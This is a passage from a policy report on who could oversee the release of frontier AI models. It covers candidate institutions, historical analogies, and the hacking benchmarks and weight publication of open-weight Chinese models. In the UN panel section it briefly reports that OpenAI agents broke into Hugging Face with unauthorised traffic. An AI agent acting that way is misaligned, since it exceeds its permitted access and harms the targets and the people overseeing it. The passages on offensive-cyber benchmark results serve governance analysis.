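The most damaging breach would come from country A. Its government could decide on day 0 that the model was a national security asset, classify the test results and send no notice. The other members might not find out for months. Once they did, they could stop sending country A their own warnings and drop its companies from the mutual recognition of tests. These penalties matter much less to a country whose companies build most of the frontier models, as American companies do now, than to one that needs the others'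 information.

Members could find some of the framework's weaker points by rehearsing. In April the World Health Organization ran Polaris II, an exercise in which countries practised responding to a major disease outbreak, and the World Internet Conference suggests that AI authorities learn from it. A weekend exercise with a fictional AI model would test whether six governments could answer one another's messages in three days, and would cost very little.

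## Which institutions could host the framework?

An agreement like the one in the six-country example would need someone to receive the notices, arrange the tests, keep the list of defenders and convene a review panel within days. No existing institution does all of this. The table compares seven candidates, three of which are still plans or proposals.

| Candidate | Technical skill | Access to secrets | Speed | Members | Power over companies |
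|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | High, through its members | Some company secrets | Potentially fast | Six US companies | None |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Probably high | Undecided | Up to 30 days per model in the original plan | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first | Not set out |
| Network of government AI institutes | High in a few members | Held by single institutes | 20 months to its first guidance | Nine countries and the EU | None of its own |
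| G7 and OECD | Good on policy, little testing | Little | Slow | Mostly rich democracies | None |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Good on science, no testing | What others disclose | Months | All UN members | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (China's proposal) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Any country, in principle | None in the 2025 proposal |
| AI threat fusion center (US proposal) | Shared by agencies and companies | Its main purpose | Potentially fast | United States | None; it would share information |

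None of the candidate institutions has clear power over companies, so any host would rely on national regulators for enforcement. The choice among them therefore depends mostly on the other four tests.

### Bodies run by the companies

The Frontier Model Forum already runs something like an early-warning system. In March 2025 its six members agreed to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, attempts to break into them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company may use what it learns only for safety and security, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols.

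The warnings go to other companies, though, and in May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share them with governments. A month later, its director argued in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) that Mythos should not have surprised anyone. Researchers had forecast in early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would reach 87% a year later, and Mythos scored 93%. If he is right, the Forum's members were well placed to see the trend, but he concedes that policymakers knew little about it.

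Making the Forum the official recipient of notices could also undermine its current work. The Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to legal reporting duties. The companies have an interest in that conclusion, but it is probably true. Meserole would rather build on existing channels than create new institutions, because trust takes time to develop. That is a good reason to keep the Forum as a private channel between engineers and to send legally required notices elsewhere.

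Three of the Forum's members want a stronger body as well. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led organisation that would vet models before release and could slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He based the proposal on FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates US stockbrokers. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Hassabis thought industry would have to provide most of the money, because testers need expensive staff and a lot of computing power (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*).

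By September the plan had lost its federal supervisor. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies would go ahead without one and hoped to launch by early 2027. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents and would certify outside auditors, but nobody has set out its enforcement powers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the same report, adds that the White House version stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. The planners had not decided whether the authority would test models itself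 or leave that to CAISI.

FINRA is a weak comparison for an authority without federal backing. US law requires most stockbrokers to join FINRA, a government agency supervises it, and FINRA can fine members or bar them from the business. A company could leave a voluntary authority that told it to delay a release.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* identifies three problems with even the supervised version. Companies would pay their own assessors, an arrangement similar to the one between credit-rating agencies and the firms they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. A body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. And governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would hesitate to let an American industry body set international standards. The paper proposes letting companies fund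 shared testing equipment but not the process that defines "safe". That would help with the first problem but not the other two.

### The network of government institutes

The obvious host for shared tests is the network that links AISI, CAISI and their counterparts abroad. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES, with the UK as coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

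Its members have practised working together. NAAIMES's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a joint exercise on whether models follow safety rules in different languages. It lists nine of the ten members as participants, all except the United States. NAAIMES's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a second exercise, which tested AI agents in areas including cybersecurity, fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

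The network finished its first guidance for outside testers in July 2026. That guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), explains how to choose a test, get a model to perform at its best and check an automatic grader against human judgement. It does not cover how to interpret results. It also leaves out attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful, and a decision about a model like Mythos depends mostly on these three. Members plan to work on testing agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

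Secrecy is a harder problem than agreeing on test methods. AISI and CAISI get early access to models under their own agreements with developers, and the Australian and Kenyan institutes have no automatic right to see the findings. Canada's institute has argued that testers should publish as much as possible and withhold only sensitive material, such as jailbreak details and dangerous test questions. That is a sensible rule for public reporting, but members of a release agreement would sometimes need the withheld material too.

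National interests also matter. CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Any member would advocate for its own country's interests, but the United States is also home to most of the companies whose models the other members want to examine.

In November the network gained some political support when Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. They promised a common framework for testing frontier models and a public repository for results that are safe to share, and saw a role for the network in making results comparable (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The initial signatories did not include the American, British or Chinese governments, or Google,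 Meta or xAI. The declaration leaves oversight with national authorities.

Despite these gaps, the network is the best candidate for the technical work. Its stronger members already test unreleased models, and it could start mutual recognition with a few members that trust one another. It would first need a secure way to exchange results and an agreement that a testing government may pass on a warning without asking the developer.

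### The G7 and the OECD

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies whose meetings the EU also attends, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, turned the code into a questionnaire in February 2025, and by April 20 companies and other organisations had answered it, each describing how it manages risk. The OECD has also worked on a common definition of an AI incident and collects examples from the news.

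The G7 can bring the right people together quickly. On 17 June 2026, five days after the US order took Anthropic's models offline, President Trump, Sam Altman and Hassabis had lunch with the other leaders in Evian, France. But the G7 has no permanent staff, so it could start an agreement but not run one. The OECD has the staff and could keep the definitions, count the days and publish summaries. But it has no laboratory, usually needs its members' consensus, and does not include China.

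More governments now want stronger controls. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

### The United Nations and China's proposal

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve as individuals rather than for their governments. The Assembly asked the panel for evidence relevant to policy, but not for instructions to governments. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

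The panel published its first short study on 21 September 2026, about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts its main findings. OpenAI engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its importance until an audit in July. The panel concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable systems.

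Two months from audit to study is quick for a UN body but much too slow for an emergency order that needs a review within ten days. The panel also relies on what companies choose to disclose. Its studies would be more useful at the regular reviews of thresholds, where members need an account of the evidence from people no single government controls.

The Security Council could in theory bind every country, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. When the Council discussed AI on 23 September, Altman called for national and international standards. A year earlier, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

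In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. The proposal emphasised access to AI for poorer countries and common rules and standards, but did not describe a testing laboratory or a power to delay releases. Such a body could reach governments that have no seat in the G7, the OECD or the network, and whose hospitals run the same software as everyone else's. One weakness, shared with Hassabis's US-led body, is that the leading government would be home to some of the companies under review.

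### A fusion center for secret warnings

Intelligence agencies know something about who is seeking dangerous capabilities, and developers know what their models can do, but neither side has all the information. Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) argues for an AI threat fusion center where the US government and companies would combine what they know. She describes the June dispute as a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went. Research groups including the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Center for a New American Security have suggested similar channels.

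Hersman expects the next crisis to involve biology, where the need is greater. Cyberattacks are common, and defenders have had years to set up ways to exchange warnings, but she finds no established channel through which government and AI companies can discuss biological attacks, which are rare. In one 2025 test, a model outscored 94% of expert virologists. She notes that the test measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon, and that telling the two apart may require secret information about what attackers have tried and where they got stuck.

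An American center could not run an international agreement, because it would hold information the United States would not give to most other members. But it could improve the warnings the United States sends them. A short notice that a model had passed the biology threshold, even with intelligence details removed, would still give a foreign health ministry reason to prepare.

### Several centres that check one another

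Rosenbacke and colleagues doubt that any single institution can control frontier AI. Their paper, *Who Can Say No?*, borrows the idea of polycentric governance from political science, in which several partly independent centres watch one another, each with its own means of pressure. Developers can publish how they make decisions. Governments can refuse to buy from a company that won't answer questions about its controls, investors can withhold money, and hospitals and banks can choose another supplier.

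The plan has three stages:

1. A company publishes who can stop a release, who can override that person, how long each model took to build and how long outsiders took to check it. It can do this alone without slowing down.
2. Companies sign a contract that lets an outside supervisor stop certain actions, such as releasing a model above a stated capability level. The strongest powers take effect only after a set number of companies have signed, so the first one doesn't lose ground.
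3. Governments turn the arrangement into law.

The supervisor would work inside the company and have the power to stop it, but would be paid from a common fund, and the company could not dismiss them. This arrangement goes further than inviting in outside evaluators, as several companies have done. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that such evaluators have no other significant business with the company and keep control of what they publish. Evaluators who meet those conditions can publish findings that embarrass the company, but they still have no power to stop it.

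Rosenbacke and colleagues also sketch a small independent body to judge the companies' answers. It would have five to seven members, none of them from a company under review, and no contributor could supply more than 20% of its funding. It would not test models. It would close if nobody took part within two years.

History offers some support for starting by contract. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York banks' clearing house examined its own members and suspended or expelled those that failed, and statute took over later. But the banks had good reason to police one another because a panic at one could spread to the rest, whereas an AI developer may lose much less when a competitor's model helps somebody attack a power grid.

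Customers and investors have a similar problem. A hospital that refuses to buy a model protects itself from the model's mistakes, but not from criminals who use it. An investor may profit from a release that harms strangers. Their pressure works best against harm to themselves, but the case for public authority over releases rests on harm to outsiders. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a company could walk away from the contract just when stopping became expensive, and that law would eventually be necessary. They also disclose that three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may benefit if companies adopt the idea.

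Having several checkers still makes sense if few of them hold a veto. Together they are less likely to miss a dangerous model, but if each could veto a release, they would also block more safe models, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If an objection only had to be published and answered, it would cause the developer some delay and embarrassment.

Under an agreement on release, institutes in the network could run the tests, and a small office at the OECD could receive the notices and track the deadlines. The Forum could carry technical warnings between companies, and the UN panel could report on whether the thresholds still make sense. The developer's own government could keep the power to stop a release.

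None of these bodies could plausibly handle the quick review of an emergency order. Reviewers would need to see secret evidence, answer within days and be independent of the government that gave the order. Members would probably have to create a standing list of experts from several countries, with security clearances arranged in advance.

### Nuclear inspections

People often suggest the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for AI. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check the declarations with measurements, seals and cameras. A mismatch is evidence that a declaration is inaccurate, as in 1992, when the agency's samples from North Korea did not fit the country's account of the plutonium it had produced.

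The inspectors were right, but they couldn't make North Korea comply. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq, by contrast, hid a weapons programme from inspectors while they visited the sites it had declared, and its full extent became known only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency adopted a protocol that lets inspectors look beyond declared sites, though only in countries that accept it.

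The practice of checking declarations would carry over to AI. A developer could declare who had access to a restricted model, and inspectors could compare the list with the server logs. They would also need a way to look for undeclared use, as the IAEA learned in Iraq. Rivals can accept such inspections. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto missile sites.

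The IAEA's method of counting nuclear material would not work for AI models. The agency treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a possible bomb, and if someone takes that much, a count shows it is missing. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a count would not reveal the theft.

### Aircraft certification

In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets minimum standards, and each country certifies the aircraft that its manufacturers design. Other countries generally accept the certificate if the standards behind it are high enough. The organisation audits national regulators, not airlines or manufacturers. Countries also enforce the standards themselves. The United States, for example, does not let airlines add American routes if their home regulator falls short of the standards.

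In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed the same structure for AI, called jurisdictional certification. An international body would certify countries whose rules and enforcement met a common standard. Members would refuse to import goods if they were made with AI from an uncertified country, and could also deny such countries the chips that AI needs. The international body would not have to inspect every company, and countries with weak rules would have a commercial reason to improve them.

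Mutual recognition depends on the home regulator, and the Boeing 737 MAX showed how that can fail. US officials had left much of the checking to Boeing, and two crashes killed 346 people. After the second, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft within a day, and the United States followed two days later, after many other countries. European regulators then did their own review before letting it fly again. Mutual recognition worked tolerably in the end because each country had kept the right to refuse. An AI agreement should preserve that right, at least for use on a member's own territory.

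Aviation moves more slowly than AI. Certifying a new airliner takes years, and the design may then fly for decades. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. Aviation regulators also mostly agree on how to measure whether a wing is strong enough, whereas the network's first guidance on AI tests doesn't cover how to interpret the results.

### Export controls on intrusion software

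The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries, including the United States and Russia but not China, that keeps common lists of weapons and dual-use goods. Members decide by consensus, and each applies the lists through its own laws. In December 2013 they added systems for controlling and delivering "intrusion software" to the lists, mainly to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments.

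Security researchers soon found that the wording could cover their own tools. When the United States published a draft rule in 2015, companies feared they would need licences to discuss security flaws with their own foreign staff. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the legal uncertainty. The US government sought to renegotiate the wording, and in 2017 members exempted disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

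The exemptions are the part that a release agreement should copy. Its first draft should protect defenders' work, including work by people of different nationalities at the same company. The US order of June 2026 caused almost the same problem for foreign employees, and officials had to exempt them afterwards.

Control lists are poorly suited to hosted models because they describe items that a seller delivers to a buyer, such as spyware control systems. The same model can write an exploit for one customer and a cover letter for the next, so it is more useful to distinguish by use and user. Consensus among 42 governments is also too slow for thresholds that may need changing every six months.

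### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December a US advisory board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

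Scientists who monitored bird flu had a legitimate use for those details, so the obvious compromise was to give the full papers only to them. Nobody set up a workable system for choosing the recipients and keeping the information secret. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay. In March the US board reversed its position after seeing revised papers, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence before he could publish. Both papers had appeared by June.

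An AI review body could be independent in the same way as the board, which could advise against publication without owning the research or profiting from it, and could change its mind when the evidence changed. But the board saw the work late, after the experiments were finished and the papers written. An AI reviewer who first hears of a capability in launch week would have the same problem.

Access is easier to restrict for a hosted AI model than it was for the papers, because a developer can let a vaccine researcher use the model without handing over a file that the researcher could forward. But a model is harder to review. The board could read each paper in full and know what publication would reveal. Nobody can read a model that way, so reviewers can only try to draw out its abilities and may miss some.

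### Disclosure of software flaws

Coordinated disclosure handles thousands of software flaws a year without a treaty or central authority. A researcher reports a flaw privately to the software's maker, and the two agree on a date for publication. If a flaw affects many companies, a coordinator can bring them together. The first coordinator, the CERT Coordination Center, opened in 1988 after a self-copying program disabled a sizeable part of the early internet.

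Vulnerability disclosure works largely because researchers set deadlines. Software makers used to ignore reports of flaws or threaten the people who sent them. A researcher who will publish after 90 days gives the maker a reason to fix the flaw, and needs nobody's permission to publish. An expiry date on restricted access to an AI capability would give software makers the same reason to hurry.

Coordinated disclosure is weakest when many parties must keep a secret and someone has to decide whom to tell. In June 2017 researchers told Intel about Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of most modern processors. Companies worked on fixes for about six months, and the news leaked a few days before the planned announcement. Intel had reportedly told selected customers, including Chinese companies, before it told the US government. An agreement on releasing AI capabilities would have to settle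 in advance who is told first, because a company in a hurry may otherwise choose its best customers.

The repair step in software disclosure doesn't carry over to AI capabilities. The maker of a flawed program can fix it, and users then learn from the publication that they should install the update. But a model's ability to find flaws affects thousands of programs with different makers, and no single fix removes the danger. If some of those programs are still unprotected on day 90, publishing how to get the model to attack them would mostly help attackers.

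## Can the framework work with open-weight models and with China?

A restriction on a dangerous capability works only until somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model. After that, attackers can download the capability, and the restriction mostly limits people who follow the rules. The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai, so an agreement that left out China would work only until one of those companies released a comparable model.

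### How good are the Chinese models at hacking?

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. In between, British and American government testers measured its hacking skills and published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Their first test, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model is given a known flaw and tries to turn it into an attack. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, starting with causing a crash, then reading and changing memory it shouldn't reach, and finally running any code on the target. K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, previously the best open-weight model, scored 24%, and the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The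 Decoder. The last stage matters most because it gives the attacker control. K3 never reached it in the 41 tasks, while the best closed models reached it in 20 on average.

The second test used the 32-step company network that Mythos Preview had taken over in the spring. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading US models. It took over the whole network in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven.

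UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary. They had switched off the US models' separate safeguards, so those models could do more in the tests than they would for an ordinary customer. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any attack. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers could run only some of their tests, and K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone. The network had no defenders, and one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a separate test by the security company Irregular, found similar results. K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks but had no verified successes on Irregular's harder set of tasks.

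Three months later Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with substantially more post-training, the stage in which a developer improves a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The UK's AISI tested it on three new simulated networks and reported on 8 December, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that no open-weight model had reached this level before. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives these details:

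| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro captured it | Claude Mythos 5 captured it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Basic protection, and the model starts inside | 3 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 |
| Patched machines, and the model starts outside | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| No known weakness | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The differences are too small to show that either model is better. Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. The tests again included no active defenders. AISI also did not test exploit writing, where K3 had been furthest behind, so K3.1 Pro may still trail Mythos 5 there.

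Moonshot's K3 lagged well behind in July. By October, Moonshot had trained it further into K3.1 Pro, which could match June's best closed model on these networks. Anyone with enough computing power could do the same to open weights they had downloaded, so a test on the day of publication can understate what the weights will later be able to do.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI measures the lag by finding the closed model that an open one matches and counting the months between their releases. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. On simulated networks it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore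 put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

K3.1 Pro appeared about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so the lag has broadly held, but the models that become public at the end of it are now more capable. When AISI published its July estimate, it didn't know whether open-weight developers could repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. Moonshot has now repeated it, at least on the simulated networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects today's best closed models to have open-weight equivalents in 2027.

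These estimates cover hacking only, and AISI thinks its tests slightly understate the open models because it did little to maximize their performance. The open models were also cheaper to run. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on tasks that both solved every time. An attacker can partly make up for a weaker model by making more attempts for the same money.

The lag may be partly due to closed models' safeguards, which also slow down the companies that copy them. The Decoder mentions distillation as a possible explanation for K3's weak exploit scores, after a US allegation that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable. If the allegation is true, Moonshot would have learned little about exploits from Fable, whose filters divert such requests to a weaker model. K3.1 Pro's results suggest that any such effect doesn't last long.

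### What is a delay worth?

Suppose a new model can find 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Vetted defenders get it six months before anyone can download an equivalent, and software makers repair 1,000 flaws a month. When the downloadable equivalent arrives, 4,000 flaws are still unrepaired. The table shows how this hypothetical number changes with the repair rate and the length of the defenders' head start.

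| Repairs per month | Open after 4 months | Open after 6 months | Open after 10 months |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 65 | 9,740 | 9,610 | 9,350 |
| 500 | 8,000 | 7,000 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest rate is roughly that of Anthropic's open-source scan, in which maintainers had fixed 97 flaws about six weeks after the April announcement. At that rate, even ten months would achieve very little. Each extra month of delay allows 65 more repairs at the rate in the first row and up to 2,000 at the rate in the last. A framework that made developers wait longer but paid nobody to fix volunteer-run software would waste most of the time it gained. Governments also have more control over the repair rate than over the lag, which depends on what foreign competitors can build.

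The calculation leaves out three things. If makers repair the most dangerous flaws first, the 4,000 still open after six months will do less harm than the first 4,000 would have. But programmers keep adding flaws. If they add 200 a month that the model can find, 5,200 will be open instead of 4,000. Users also have to install the repairs, and many take months to do it.

The most important assumption is that no attacker has an equivalent model during the delay. A foreign intelligence agency might have built or stolen one. In that case, all 10,000 flaws are exposed from the first day, and keeping the model from other defenders only slows the repairs. If open release doubled the repair rate to 2,000 a month, makers would finish in five months instead of ten.

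### The case for openness

Attackers may already have the capability, which is a strong argument for publishing weights and does not depend on anyone's good intentions. Moonshot adds that more organisations can then inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). A company like Anthropic chooses defenders by how many people their code affects, so a small regional bank with an unusual program may never be chosen, but it could use an open-weight model without asking for access.

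AISI points out that open weights also offer stability, since a provider can't change or discontinue a model that users run themselves. Although AISI gives the most precise warnings about the risks of open models, its own Model Transparency team uses them for research that needs direct access to a model's inner workings.

Countries without a frontier developer have a further reason to want open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. After the June order showed that Washington could cut off even close allies within hours, they recommended open-weight models as one of several hedges. According to Lawfare, a US website on law and security, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised access without borders. Z.ai must have prepared the release beforehand, but the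 order gave it a selling point. The day after the release, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own open model, built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Keeping a model closed does not prevent misuse either. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its hosted coding agent to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and it linked the group to the Chinese state. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and the group broke into a few of the targets. Woodward and Rogoyski add that campaigns like this have so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. If that remains true, basic security will protect hospitals better than any rule about model weights.

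The espionage case also supports the other side, however, because Anthropic could see the misuse only on a model that it hosted.

Most of the benefits of openness also survive a short delay. A researcher can study a model that is a few months old, and a firm that wants to keep its data private can run one. The exception is a defender who needs the newest hacking abilities now and has no other way to get them, such as a European power company shut out of Mythos. For that defender, guaranteed access to a hosted model would partly substitute for open weights. Asking open-weight developers to wait would therefore be much easier to justify under a framework that offers fair access abroad.

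### What export controls can and cannot do

Export controls require a licence before a transfer, so there is nothing left to license once a file is on thousands of computers. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

US rules reflect this limit and generally do not cover technology that anyone can obtain without restriction. In January 2025 the US government introduced a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, as the law firm King & Spalding explained. It withdrew the rule in May 2025. Under the rule, a developer needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but the controls did not apply to weights it had made available to everyone. Few developers would give away a model that cost hundreds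 of millions of dollars just to avoid applying for a licence, but some give models away for other reasons.

The useful controls apply before a model is published. A government can restrict exports of the chips and chip-making equipment that a foreign developer needs, require its own companies to protect closed weights against theft, and try to stop distillation. These measures don't let Washington prevent a Chinese company from publishing a model that it trained on chips it already has.

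Just Security argues that export controls still impose real costs in chip-making equipment and may buy time, but can no longer determine who leads in AI when innovation spreads through open weights. Buying time may be enough for the safety of shared infrastructure. In the invented example, two more months at 1,000 repairs a month would fix another 2,000 flaws. But controls also give the targeted country a reason to build its own supply and refuse cooperation, so a government that wants an agreement on release has to take that into account.

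### Releasing weights in stages

Several proposals fall between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recommend tiers of openness based on a model's assessed risk and demonstrated safety. The World Internet Conference's proposal also includes phased release.

Moonshot has already adopted a simple version of such a framework for itself. It says it aims not to publish weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports the company's claim that the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and its view that capabilities should spread gradually. This resembles the head start for defenders that Western proposals are meant to guarantee, though Moonshot chose the terms and checks its own compliance.

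The company also tried to make the model worse at hacking. It had noticed that this skill grew steadily during post-training, partly because of security material in the general training data and partly because of security exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It tested the effect by asking the model to write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, given the source code and a short hint. Within three attempts, a version trained without these removals solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the version for release solved 81.0%.

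Filtering the data thus doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But an attacker needs only one working exploit, and K3.1 Pro is still better at this than K3 was. Anyone who downloads the weights could also retrain the model on security material. Filtering is worth doing, and Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, but an 81% success rate is far too high for filtering to replace a delay.

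Moonshot's rule also depends on what one compares the model with. Only vetted organisations ever had the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. K3.1 Pro may not have extended the absolute limit, but it probably did give unvetted attackers something new. A better rule would ask how long defenders had been able to use a capability before its open release:

| What the model can do with safeguards off | When its developer could publish the weights |
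|---|---|
| No more than existing open-weight models | At once |
| More than those, but no more than a model that defenders have already used for 90 days | After outside tests, including tests of a version with further training |
| More than any model that defenders have used for 90 days | Only after defenders have had 90 days with it or an equivalent |

K3.1 Pro would fall into the middle row on AISI's evidence, because vetted defenders had used Mythos 5 for most of the period since June. Moonshot could then have published the weights after outside tests. However, it allowed only 11 days between the hosted launch on 24 October and its deadline for publishing the weights, as it had for K3 in July. The testers finished their preliminary work on K3 in time, but their results for K3.1 Pro came 45 days after its launch, when the weights were already public. A fixed interval of 60 days would have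 let the public see the test results before the weights were released, and Moonshot could have sold access to the hosted model throughout.

### What China wants

Parts of the Chinese state are proud of the country's open models. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* praises K3 as close to the best closed models. Open weights also let Chinese companies win users abroad who might not trust a service hosted in China. Those users would lose interest if the newest version always came late.

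On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and altering malware, and restrict exports of AI tools that help find software flaws. AsiaOne reports that it cites the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure and core government systems, which also worries Western governments.

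Other motives are visible too. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the draft would also ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. It quotes analysts who speak of preventing the outflow of core technology, which is an industrial aim as much as a safety one. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the ministry calls the revision routine and not directed at any country. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) presents the revision as compatible with openness to the world.

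How China's draft export controls would affect open weights depends on whether Beijing counts publication as an export. The draft separates transferring a technology from giving access to a service, and leaves some digital services outside the controls on large models, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). Publishing weights looks more like a transfer than a service. If officials agreed, they could require a licence before a company published a model with strong hacking abilities. If they exempted published files, as the United States does, a Chinese company might need a licence to sell a flaw-finding tool abroad but not to give away a model that does the same work. The question is already practical, because Z.ai was making the weights of GLM-5.3 public at about the time the draft appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China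 Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

China also has an interest in American models. The think-tank member who asked Anthropic for Mythos and was refused may not have spoken for the Chinese government, but Chinese hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones and were not part of Project Glasswing. The US and Chinese governments planned talks on AI for September, but no agreement on release has followed.

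### What each side could gain from a narrow agreement

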